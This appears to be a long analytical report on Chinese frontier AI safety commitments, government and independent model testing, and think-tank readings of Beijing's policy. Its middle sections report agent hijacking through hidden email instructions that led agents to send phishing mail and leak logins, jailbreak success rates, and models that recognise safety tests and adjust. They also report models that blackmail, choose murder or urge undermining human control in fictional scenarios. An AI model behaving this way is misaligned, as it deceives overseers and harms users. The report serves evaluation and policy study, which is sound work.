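At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Z.ai was the only one from mainland China, though the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories agreed to define the level at which risks from their models would be intolerable and to explain how they would keep risks below it. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, they would not develop or deploy it. They also agreed to publish a safety framework covering these points by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

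None of the three Chinese signatories met the deadline. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Z.ai. The company had promised to publish one by a specific date, so the missing document is much stronger evidence than an ordinary omission. It shows that Z.ai did not keep a public commitment, but not that the company has no internal rules.

Mistral had signed the same commitments and had no framework either. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which did publish frameworks, had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near a danger threshold. Outsiders could criticise those changes because they had the earlier texts to compare, but if Z.ai has an internal framework and relaxes it, nobody abroad will know.

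In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed domestic safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. CAICT uses the alliance to get companies to take part in its tests, according to ChinAI. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about how they manage safety. The text resembles the Seoul commitments in several places, but it sets no deadline for companies to publish a framework.

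That makes the domestic commitments harder to break and harder to check. A company could meet most of them without publishing anything that a foreigner would find. The institute's expert panel gave companies slightly higher marks for signing relevant commitments, though one expert dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so their higher marks were presumably for signing the domestic ones.

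#### The delayed weights of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, holding back the model's weights (its trained parameters) and citing safety. The institute's grades don't reflect this because it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

The delay is better evidence than a signature because the company could lose users by waiting. Developers who want to run a model on their own machines may turn to a competitor if the weights are late. The delay also fits the warning in Framework 3.0 about downloaded copies that the developer can't repair. According to the SemiAnalysis review, the document released with GLM-5.3 came closer to an assessment of cyber or biological danger than anything released with other Chinese launches, which fits the stated reason for the delay.

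The delay may also have had a commercial motive. While a company holds back the weights, anyone who wants the model has to use the company's own service or one it approves, which can bring in revenue. Z.ai could have had both motives. Readers could judge them better by looking at what it did during the delay. If it ran further tests, published the results and changed the model or its safeguards, safety was probably a real reason. If it later released the same weights with no new information, the commercial explanation would look stronger.

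The delay shows that a leading Chinese developer will sometimes hold back a model and publicly cite safety as the reason. But one case is not enough to tell whether Z.ai would do so again if a stronger competitor were about to release a model, or whether other companies would follow.

### How far should silence lower belief in testing?

Suppose that 50 out of 100 companies test their models, and that 10% of those 50 publish the results. The other 50 publish nothing. That leaves 95 silent companies, 45 of which tested. An observer who learns that a company is silent should therefore lower the chance that it tested from 50% to about 47%.

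The starting estimate makes little difference to the size of the drop. At a publication rate of 10%, an observer who began at 80% should end at about 78%, and one who began at 20% should end at about 18%. A single silence at that rate never justifies a drop of more than about 2.6 percentage points.

Repeated silence is harder to interpret. Suppose a company that tests every model decides separately for each release whether to publish the results, with a 10% chance of publishing. Ten silent releases in a row should then lower an initial 50% estimate that the company tests its models to about 26%, and 30 should lower it to about 4%. But a company may have a policy of never publishing safety results. If one in ten testing companies always publishes and the other nine never do, the first silent release lowers the estimate to 47% and the next 29 don't change it.

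A company's record helps to distinguish between these cases. Its silence about a major model is more informative if it has published results for other models, because it then has no blanket policy against doing so. A company that has never published any results looks worse, even though its silence is less informative.

The same reasoning shows how little the 31 published results reveal about the amount of testing. The total number of tested models depends on the share of test results that companies publish:

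| If companies publish this share of their test results | They tested this many models | Share of the 857 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 62 | 7.2% |
| 10% | 310 | 36% |
| 3.6% | 857 | 100% |

So the SemiAnalysis count is consistent with anything from almost no testing to testing of every model. To narrow that range, an observer needs evidence about the publication rate, and the 10% above is only an assumption.

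There is some reason to expect a higher rate for a company's main models, because developers usually publish a technical report on them with many scores for mathematics, programming and other skills. Adding a good safety score would take almost no extra work. A developer that reports dozens of abilities but says nothing about biological weapons therefore gives slightly stronger reason for doubt than one that publishes no report. For minor variants, which may have no report, silence means almost nothing.

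A lack of reported problems is no more reliable as evidence. The experts on the institute's panel disagreed over how to grade companies with no known whistleblower policy and no known complaints from staff. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported. But if employees have no safe way to complain, outsiders would expect to hear nothing whether or not there were problems.

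### Why might a company stay silent?

The simplest explanation for a company's silence is that it didn't test. A company that releases a new model every three weeks may well skip safety tests for minor variants, and one with few safety staff may skip them for important models. If so, outsiders should keep finding basic faults that a routine test would have caught. But this explanation doesn't fit every case. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, even though DeepSeek has an F in the index. Someone at the company had probably worked on those controls, and presumably had some way to check whether they were effective.

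Another possibility is that companies report only to regulators. There is good evidence of this for ordinary content. The institute describes the national standard on generative AI services, which CSET translated, as the method companies use for the assessments required for filing. Companies therefore test for the harms the standard lists, and the results go to the CAC instead of the public. Similarly, CAICT anonymized most of the reported results from its tests, so a search for a named model's results would miss them.

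But this is a weaker explanation for the silence about frontier AI risk. The institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly covers such risks or sets out how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai comes closer. It lists help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but its more detailed clause on evaluation covers only cyberattacks. A company could therefore tell the regulator everything the rules require without having tested whether its model can help with biological weapons.

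Commercial caution is harder to observe. A bad result could frighten customers, attract a regulator's attention at home or give a foreign government a reason to restrict the model. Chinese companies have particular reason to worry about foreign restrictions, because American officials already accuse Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai of supporting the Chinese military, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. If caution were the main reason for the silence, companies would tend to publish good results and withhold bad ones. The few published scores would then overstate the safety of Chinese models, and the many missing ones would make the companies look more careless than they are.

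Finally, executives may believe that setting safety standards is the state's job. An American company that publishes its own danger thresholds is setting standards where its government has mostly set none, but a Chinese company that did so might seem to be preempting the CAC or TC260. The institute accepts part of this argument, suggesting that voluntary commitments in China may be scarce partly because of what regulators expect and how companies deal with them. But its experts reply that waiting for instructions is a poor strategy when the technology changes faster than the rules.

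A binding duty to publish would help distinguish these explanations. Companies that already had results but saw publication as the state's decision could comply within days. Those that feared the commercial effects would probably lobby for exemptions or publish as little as the rule allowed. Companies that had never run the tests would need months to produce useful results.

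## What do tests of Chinese models show that documents cannot?

If a Chinese model is open-weight, anyone with enough computing power can download it and test whether it will help with a cyberattack. They don't have to wait for the developer to publish a result, and the developer doesn't control which questions they ask or whether they publish the answers. Other testers can repeat the work on an identical copy, even if the company later withdraws the model.

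Outside testing of GLM-5.2 directly filled a gap in disclosure. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026 without publishing results on its ability to carry out cyberattacks, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards against misuse. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated three weeks later, has results on all three. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main tester of AI models and part of the Commerce Department.

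### What did the American government find?

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. To check that its copy worked properly, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. This was sensible because small details of the set-up can affect scores. The model's mathematics scores, for example, fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about level overall with an OpenAI model from six months earlier. The size of the gap depended a lot on the test (all scores are percentages):

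| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

PortBench is private, so no developer can have trained a model on its questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Training on public questions can't fully explain the gap, since it is also wide on ExploitBench, which is public.

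The results on safeguards were mixed. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack step by step and contain no openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so it can't show that they would help anyone make a weapon.

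#### Where "12 times" comes from

The claim that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions comes from an evaluation that CAISI released on 30 September 2025. The claim concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while doing an ordinary task for a user, such as dealing with email. In one scenario that CAISI built for such tests, the hidden instructions are to email everyone the user is due to meet, with a link that supposedly leads to meeting notes.

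CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model, followed malicious instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents based on the American frontier models it tested. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

So the figure covers one model and one kind of attack, and it doesn't mean that DeepSeek's models attack people unprompted. CAISI's announcement also gives only the ratio, which could come from rates of 12% and 1% or of 60% and 5%. The announcement does give both rates for jailbreaks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That ratio is also almost 12, so it is easy to confuse the two findings, but a hijacker turns the agent against its user, while a jailbreak comes from a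 user who wants the harmful answer.

The figure doesn't carry over to other Chinese models either. When CAISI tried the best of 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 in 2026, none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist attacks that a program had tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American models.

#### A joint test with Britain

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the strongest American models to step 28.5.

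K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its real success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no active defenders and a deliberately included way in, so the successful attempt is evidence only about small, poorly protected networks.

GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. Anyone comparing models across separate publications should probably ignore differences of that size.

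These results also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's red team reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, took full control of a target program in 4% of trials (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6%, and GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but reporting that a Chinese rival is close behind does little to advertise Anthropic's own models, though it could help the company in arguments about policy.

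### Concordia's risk index

Concordia AI both counts papers and tests models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with a report for the third quarter of 2025 and covered 15 developers from several countries. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the results for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score. The capability score covers tasks that could also help someone do harm, such as finding the error in a laboratory protocol. The safety score measures how reliably the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. Concordia includes honesty because a model that misrepresents its abilities or actions would be harder to control. A model with high capability and low safety poses the most risk, and Concordia tracks this with a Risk Index.

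A model's risk can therefore rise even if its safeguards are as good as before. Something like this happened with reasoning models, which had much higher capability scores than other models but roughly the same safety scores. Over the year before the first report, the highest Risk Index rose by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control.

Trends differed too much among Chinese developers to treat "Chinese models" as one group. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell in all areas except loss of control. Tencent's Hunyuan models became steadily riskier in biology. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. An observer who had only the companies' documents could not have seen any of these trends.

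According to AI Safety in China, the May 2026 report found that safety against loss of control was stagnating but safeguards against misuse had improved. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its main finding was that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

A severalfold rise is far steeper than the 17–50% rise in the first report. The models did improve fast in those months, but the new version of the platform may also use harder tests or a new formula. Readers can separate the two effects by looking for older models that Concordia scored under both versions. If their indices barely changed, the jump came from the new models. Either way, the index is built from test scores, so a threefold rise doesn't mean that a disaster has become three times as likely.

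### CAICT's changing benchmark

CAICT, the testing body under the industry ministry, launched its broad safety benchmark in April 2024, with categories such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". A year later the scope looked much smaller. The update for the first quarter of 2025, published that May, reported only on hallucinations.

Jeffrey Ding checked three safety benchmarks run by Chinese organisations that summer. As he recalled in ChinAI, only CAICT had kept updating its benchmark regularly. This is useful evidence about the other two, because a benchmark takes more staff and money to maintain than to announce. The coding tests he missed at the time put one of the 15 models in the safest category, three at low risk, nine at medium and two at high.

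Even so, the published results had become narrower. AI Safety in China found that the 2025 results covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAICT had stopped testing for power-seeking or had only stopped publishing the results.

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0, the most thorough revision so far. It added agents, uses of AI in sectors such as energy and finance, and a category for frontier risks, which includes deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. In the first results of 2026, agents that run on users' own devices rarely produced harmful text, but many struggled to refuse harmful tasks. The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks, and AI Safety in China could not tell when the rest would follow. Until CAICT publishes scores for deception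 or loss of control, the new category is better evidence of what it plans to test than of what it has tested.

#### Who signs up?

Companies register to have their models assessed. According to ChinAI, CAICT issued its call for the 2026 round in March and planned to run tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expects to do badly has a reason not to register.

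Suppose ten careful companies each have a 90% chance of passing, and ten careless ones each have a 30% chance. If all 20 took the test, about 60% would pass. If only eight of the careful companies and two of the careless ones registered, about 78% would pass. Even if the tests were fair, the pass rate would overstate how well the industry as a whole would do. A missing certificate, like a missing filing number, is weak evidence against a company.

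The coding tests may suffer less from this problem. All 15 models were open-source, so CAICT could have tested them whether or not their developers had signed up. That might be one reason the results were so unflattering.

CAICT presumably leaves most models unnamed because it needs companies to keep taking part. In one test, an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. The rate could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%, and nobody abroad can repeat the test without knowing which model it was.

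Another body under the same ministry started work on a separate benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the body was recruiting companies to help build the test. The benchmark is meant to evaluate models on six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None of the six is obviously about weapons or loss of control. It is also meant to cover 31 risks in five categories. The companies presumably know their products' faults better than the officials do, but some will help write a test they later have to take.

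### A model is not a service

Chinese rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. In a chatbot service, the company may screen questions before they reach the model and answers before users see them. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of this screening. A poor test result for a downloaded model therefore doesn't show that the company's Chinese app breaks the rules, and people running the weights can't assume they will get results as good as the app's.

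Both of CAISI's main evaluations used downloaded weights. Ticong (2025) notes this about the DeepSeek tests in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In the report on GLM-5.2, CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. It also tested safeguards on the American models with their developers' filters on, but on the Chinese models with no added filters.

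This matches what users would encounter, since the American models are available only as services and the Chinese ones can run anywhere. But it compares an American product with a Chinese model on its own. If Z.ai had trained its model to refuse as often as an American one, CAISI's method could still have shown the American product to be safer.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, the independent tester Agarwal (2026) measured how much results can differ by running the same tests on Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service and on the official weights hosted by an American company.

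| | Moonshot's service | Official weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tried to persuade people to undermine human control, when asked | 7% | 95% |
| Honesty score (out of 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Refused or blocked harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

Moonshot's filter explains most of the difference in the last row. It returned empty answers to 93% of the questions in a standard biology test, so the service looked extremely cautious even on questions the model would have answered. The other rows are harder to interpret because the model also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service, but not when Agarwal ran the weights. A test with reasoning on and the filter off would help to separate the two effects. One small organisation did the audit, and Moonshot had not yet replied to it.

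Neither column covers the app that people in China use. Agarwal reached Moonshot's service through OpenRouter, an American intermediary, and the version that the CAC reviews may have stricter filters. For severe misuse, though, it is better to test the weights, because someone planning an attack would choose the copy without a filter and could also retrain it to remove its refusals. Chinese rules do fairly little to address this risk. In a paper summarised by AI Safety in China, two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or to track how they spread.

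#### The language of the question

CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An outside observer who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship. Refusals of dangerous requests might also vary by language, in either direction, but a finding about political censorship doesn't show whether they do. Because of that possible variation, a safeguard test is hard to compare with others if it doesn't state which language it used.

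### Models that notice the test

Tests are useful only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, reported that some Chinese models had begun to recognise tests (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). Neo used a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. Only months earlier, Chinese models had hardly ever recognised such tests.

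The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for awareness of the test, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, at nearly 80%, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models.

Accounts differ on what the 60% means. The Next Web writes that K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its answers in that share of cases. The announcement of a talk by Neo's founder, *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, mentions only awareness in 60% of test instances. That is a weaker claim, because a model can notice a test and carry on regardless. Agarwal saw Kimi K3 do this. Running on its official weights, it said it was being tested in 91 of 100 runs of the blackmail scenario and used blackmail in at least 22, so it must have done both in at least 13.

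The figures for awareness also depend on who reads the transcripts. Agarwal found awareness in 1% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs, while Neo found it in 17%. Agarwal counted only explicit statements that the scenario was a test of the model. Neo may have used a looser definition that included V4 Pro's remarks that the scenario was probably fictional. For Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, one AI grader found awareness in 93% of transcripts and another in 73%. Agarwal read the same 100 transcripts and found it in all of them.

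If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the overall result understates how often it misbehaves when it doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, recognises the test in 60% of runs, and always behaves well when it recognises the test. It then misbehaves in 12.5% of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test. At 80% recognition, that rate would be 25%. Readers can check for this when testers publish separate results for runs with and without signs of awareness, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

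In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, the lowest rate of the five models shown. A year later, *From 8B to Frontier* found harmful behaviour in 0–1% of runs for the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, while DeepSeek V3.2 chose murder in 100% of runs of one fictional scenario. Agarwal recorded blackmail in 98% of runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro. American developers have probably made real progress here that DeepSeek has not, but part of their improvement could come from models that recognise the test. Test recognition is less likely to explain DeepSeek's bad scores.

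### Did the developer try?

A tester can show that a safeguard is weak, but usually can't show why. The developer may have made no effort, tried and failed, or relied on the filters around its service. UK AISI tested more than 30 advanced systems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found weaknesses in the safeguards of every one, so a successful jailbreak is not in itself a sign of neglect.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Moonshot's Kimi K3, run from its weights, refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and only 4% of harmless ones. Models don't usually behave this way by accident, so both developers almost certainly trained for it. Neither result shows if the developers checked whether their models would help with biological weapons before releasing them, or what finding would have made them delay the release.

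Changes between versions are better evidence of effort. In July 2026, testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In October, *AI Safety in China* reported that Kimi had curbed its models' cyber offence. If the testers ran the same tasks on the newer model, they could measure how much difference the curbs made.

### The same answer, opposite marks

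Testers from very different organisations agree on some important points. CAISI, UK AISI and Anthropic all found that the best Chinese open-weight models were behind the best American ones at cyberattacks. CAISI and Concordia both found stronger safeguards in the leading American models than in most Chinese ones. Concordia's finding deserves particular weight because Concordia is based in Beijing and depends on official goodwill, so it gains little by ranking American companies first.

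The testers' agreement is somewhat less independent than it looks, because many of them use the same public question sets. Tests with the same name can also differ. Concordia ran StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, with 31 jailbreak methods and found that only the GPT and Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Agarwal used a fixed set of prompts under the same name and found DeepSeek V4 Pro more resistant than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

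The testers differ most in what they measure. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and to look for "malign foreign influence". In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI therefore counted how often models repeated Communist Party narratives. It also compared prices and downloads, which have little to do with safety. The Commerce Secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAICT says it looks more at whether models comply with Chinese laws and values. When it tested DeepSeek's R1 with Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning and classed this as a new kind of security risk.

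If a model refuses to discuss a subject the Party has banned, testers in Washington would mark it down for censorship and testers in Beijing would mark it up for content safety, even if they agreed on exactly what the model did.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control. It is closer to Western work on frontier AI risk than most of CAICT's published results are, but it does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

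A tester's mandate probably affects its choice of tests more than the scores. CAISI fixed its main set of tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw any results, so it could not pick the least flattering ones afterwards. Its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also includes several very favorable findings. CAISI's own numbers are a better guide to the 2025 results than the Commerce Secretary's summary.

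## What do think-tank studies and visits add, and why do they disagree?

A test can expose a weak safeguard but not how people decided to release the model anyway, and a finished regulation rarely shows who argued for which clause. To find out, analysts trace how ideas move between institutions, interview the people involved and travel to China. They have learned a good deal this way, but they disagree widely about how much advanced AI worries the Chinese government, often based on the same few sentences.

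### Tracing an idea backwards

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment takes an idea in a Chinese rule or speech, looks for earlier versions of it in drafts, advisory reports and scholars' articles, and tries to establish who carried it from one to the next. Other people can check the links that are public documents.

Observers can trace the idea of "human control" in this way. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on principles that said AI should be safe and controllable. Two years later an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Singer and colleagues document both steps. In July 2026 Xi Jinping used almost the same words in Shanghai.

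This shows who brought the idea to a ministry five years before Xi's speech, but not that Xi got it from Xue. "Controllable" has been a stock word in Chinese AI policy for years. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of short commentaries on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS points out that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

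Rarer phrases are easier to trace. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Few people would use that term without having read Western writing on runaway AI progress. But the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take the Chinese phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

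The method is also biased towards success stories. Experts call for many things, so an analyst who starts from an adopted rule will nearly always find someone who called for it earlier. If ministries adopted one of an advisory committee's 20 proposals, tracing only that one would make the committee look influential. Tracing all 20 would give a better idea of its influence, but analysts seldom have the records to do it.

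Chinese sources sometimes support different readings of the same policy. In July 2024 a meeting of the Party leadership, the Third Plenum, called for a system to supervise AI safety without specifying the risks. A specialist interviewed by China Media Project thought the decision was the first at such a high level to mention AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than acceptable content. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a senior official from Jiangsu Province used an op-ed in the *People's Daily* to call for research on frontier safety and the controllability of large models. An analyst could cite the explainer as evidence of concern about ordinary harms, or the op-ed as evidence of concern about frontier risk. The explainer deserves more weight because it came from the central authorities.

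### Carnegie's study of CnAISDA

The Carnegie paper on CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its AI safety institute, came out in June 2025, four months after the launch. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents, but some of their most useful evidence came from simple details about CnAISDA's contact information and website. Its listed phone number and address were both at Tsinghua University, and its website seemed to exist only in English, which suggests an organisation aimed at foreigners.

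Most of the members were predictable: universities, state-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry that already worked on AI. The exception was the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had little record in AI but supports more than 20 industry bodies, including the semiconductor association. Dozens of interviews had not established why it was included, but Singer and colleagues suggest that it might handle administration or speak for industrial development among so many safety specialists.

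Singer and colleagues also could not say which part of the government supported CnAISDA. Fu Ying, who presented CnAISDA to the public, wrote that it had government support, and they found her claim credible. They named the National Development and Reform Commission as a possible source. Sheehan later reported that the commission coordinates AI policy, which makes their guess more plausible but does not confirm it.

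They concluded more firmly that CnAISDA existed mainly to represent China in international discussions. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) had described CnAISDA's purpose similarly days before the Paris launch.

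Claims about motives are harder to check than claims about budgets. Singer and colleagues thought the experts behind CnAISDA were sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government had probably backed them mostly to get a place in global talks. They also suggested the group might be influencing Xi, because the official summary of a Politburo study session in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The timing fits, but the Third Plenum had called for AI safety supervision seven months before CnAISDA's launch, so the leaders' interest may have helped to create CnAISDA rather than resulted from it.

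#### How has the study held up?

The finding about purpose has held up well. In Shanghai in July 2026, CnAISDA's name appeared on a closed-door dialogue, and there is still no sign that it tests models itself. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also describes a coalition with limited resources.

Hopes for domestic influence have fared less well. Singer and colleagues had proposed the July 2025 conference in Shanghai as an early test of whether top leaders would engage with frontier safety and make concrete commitments. China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan there, but the plan imposes no duties on developers. A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no binding national rule that explicitly covered frontier AI risk.

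Another hint is that Xi, in his 2026 speech, praised the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a milestone and did not mention CnAISDA. Beijing now seems to favour WAICO for AI diplomacy, although its purpose is rather different from CnAISDA's. WAICO, which has 29 founding signatories and is based in Shanghai, mainly helps developing countries build and use AI.

### One speech, several readings

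Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference for the first time. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He says that AI is advancing at a staggering speed and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is almost certainly a complaint about American export controls.

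Arcesati thinks the loss-of-control line is the most interesting part, since it is Xi's first known reference to loss of control in connection with AI. The foreign ministry's English summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), omits that line but keeps the one about human control. The summary also drops a classical quotation from the same passage, so an editor may have been cutting for length. But anyone who relied on the summary would have missed the new reference.

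The English versions again differ on *anquan*. In the official English, Xi asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. In *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), a version drafted by Anthropic's model Claude and edited by the newsletter Sinocism, he asks how to guarantee "safety".

#### The case that Beijing is becoming more worried

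Carnegie's China specialists have argued for some time that Beijing is becoming more concerned about frontier AI risk. Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that AI safety had become a higher priority for the government but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. The 2026 speech fits that trend. When *Qiushi* published its warning in November, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others thought the warning might reflect only the journal's own view, and it did not call for a slowdown.

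Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, also saw a shift, mainly because of where Xi placed safety in his remarks. Leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it briefly among other topics. She suggests that Chinese leaders took the risks of the most advanced models less seriously while China's own models lagged. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

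Carnegie was founded on an endowment from Andrew Carnegie, and it also takes grants. Its technology programme aims to address the governance problems and large-scale risks of new technologies, so its staff have some reason to look for openings for cooperation. But the CnAISDA paper gives a fairly unflattering account of the Chinese government's motives, which an institution that only wanted to promote cooperation would probably have left out.

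#### The case that control means Party control

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is an American nonprofit that aims to strengthen American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded it, and his philanthropy funds it. In the SCSP newsletter *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), Channing Lee argues that the American debate is between safety and speed, while the main Chinese debate is between control and speed. She asks whose control Xi means by "human control".

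Lee divides the bureaucracy roughly in two. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC want control over information. The economic planners and the industry ministry want AI in use everywhere. The official targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices are over 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A third group worries about frontier risk but seems to have much less power. Lee acknowledges that the camps overlap, since the industry ministry helped issue the labelling rules and the CAC supervises the committee that writes the safety framework.

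Her main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which lists six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. He warns that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread fast and cause unrest. The essay is good evidence of his ministry's priorities, but a minister of state security could be expected to put political security first. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) and *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) also draw on the essay, so the apparent agreement among the three articles is partly due to a shared source.

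China Media Project made a related argument a year before the speech. The project began at the University of Hong Kong and studies Chinese media and official language, so it tends to ask what the Party means by a word. Its researcher Alex Colville disputed Singer's view that the domestic commitments of December 2024 showed a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. Ten of the 17 companies that signed had also helped to write the standards on generative AI. These standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to test each service with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions monthly. Colville thought the standards were a better guide than the wording of the commitments to what the signatories meant by safety.

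The two sides are closer than they look. Colville notes that two scientists who contributed to the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan, so the same person can evidently help the state censor chatbots and worry about AI escaping human control.

#### Pulling the plug

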